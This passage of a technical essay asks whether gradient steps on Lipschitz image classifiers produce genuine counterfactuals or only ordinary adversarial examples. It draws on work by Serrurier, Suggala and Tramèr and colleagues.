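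The theory does not fully support the claim, for two reasons. First, the gradient step only reaches the boundary. From input 3, it ends at 0, where no inputs of either class occur. Class −1 lies an unknown distance further, since the score gives only the distance to the boundary. Second, the classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place. With the score x − 0.5, the step from 1 ends at 0.5, where the true class is still +1.

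For trained networks, the evidence is mainly sample pictures. Following the gradient turns a handwritten 0 into a 5, and in portraits it opens or closes mouths and changes hair colour. Serrurier and colleagues find most of the gradients visually consistent but the results on ImageNet less clear, perhaps because its 1,000 classes make transport between each pair hard to define. The sample counterfactuals also go past the decision boundary, so they cannot establish that the shortest successful attack already looks like the other class.

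Serrurier and colleagues provide stronger evidence about where the gradient points. They compared maps of the gradient's size at each pixel with records of which parts of ImageNet pictures people consider important. The maps from their networks matched the human records better than the maps from the more than 100 other networks in the comparison. This supports the view that these networks respond to relevant parts of the picture, but it doesn't show that people would assign the altered picture to the new class.

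An observation by Serrurier and colleagues suggests that crossing the network's boundary might not change the true class. On photographs of cats and dogs, the gradient mainly concerns the colour of the eyes and the size of the nose, and they infer that the classifier does not need a complete concept of a cat. A cat with different eyes and a larger nose may therefore cross the boundary and still look like a cat to everyone who sees it. Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, that picture would be an ordinary adversarial example. The rating procedure of Tramèr and colleagues could settle the question if people labelled pictures at the boundary and at several distances beyond it without seeing the originals.
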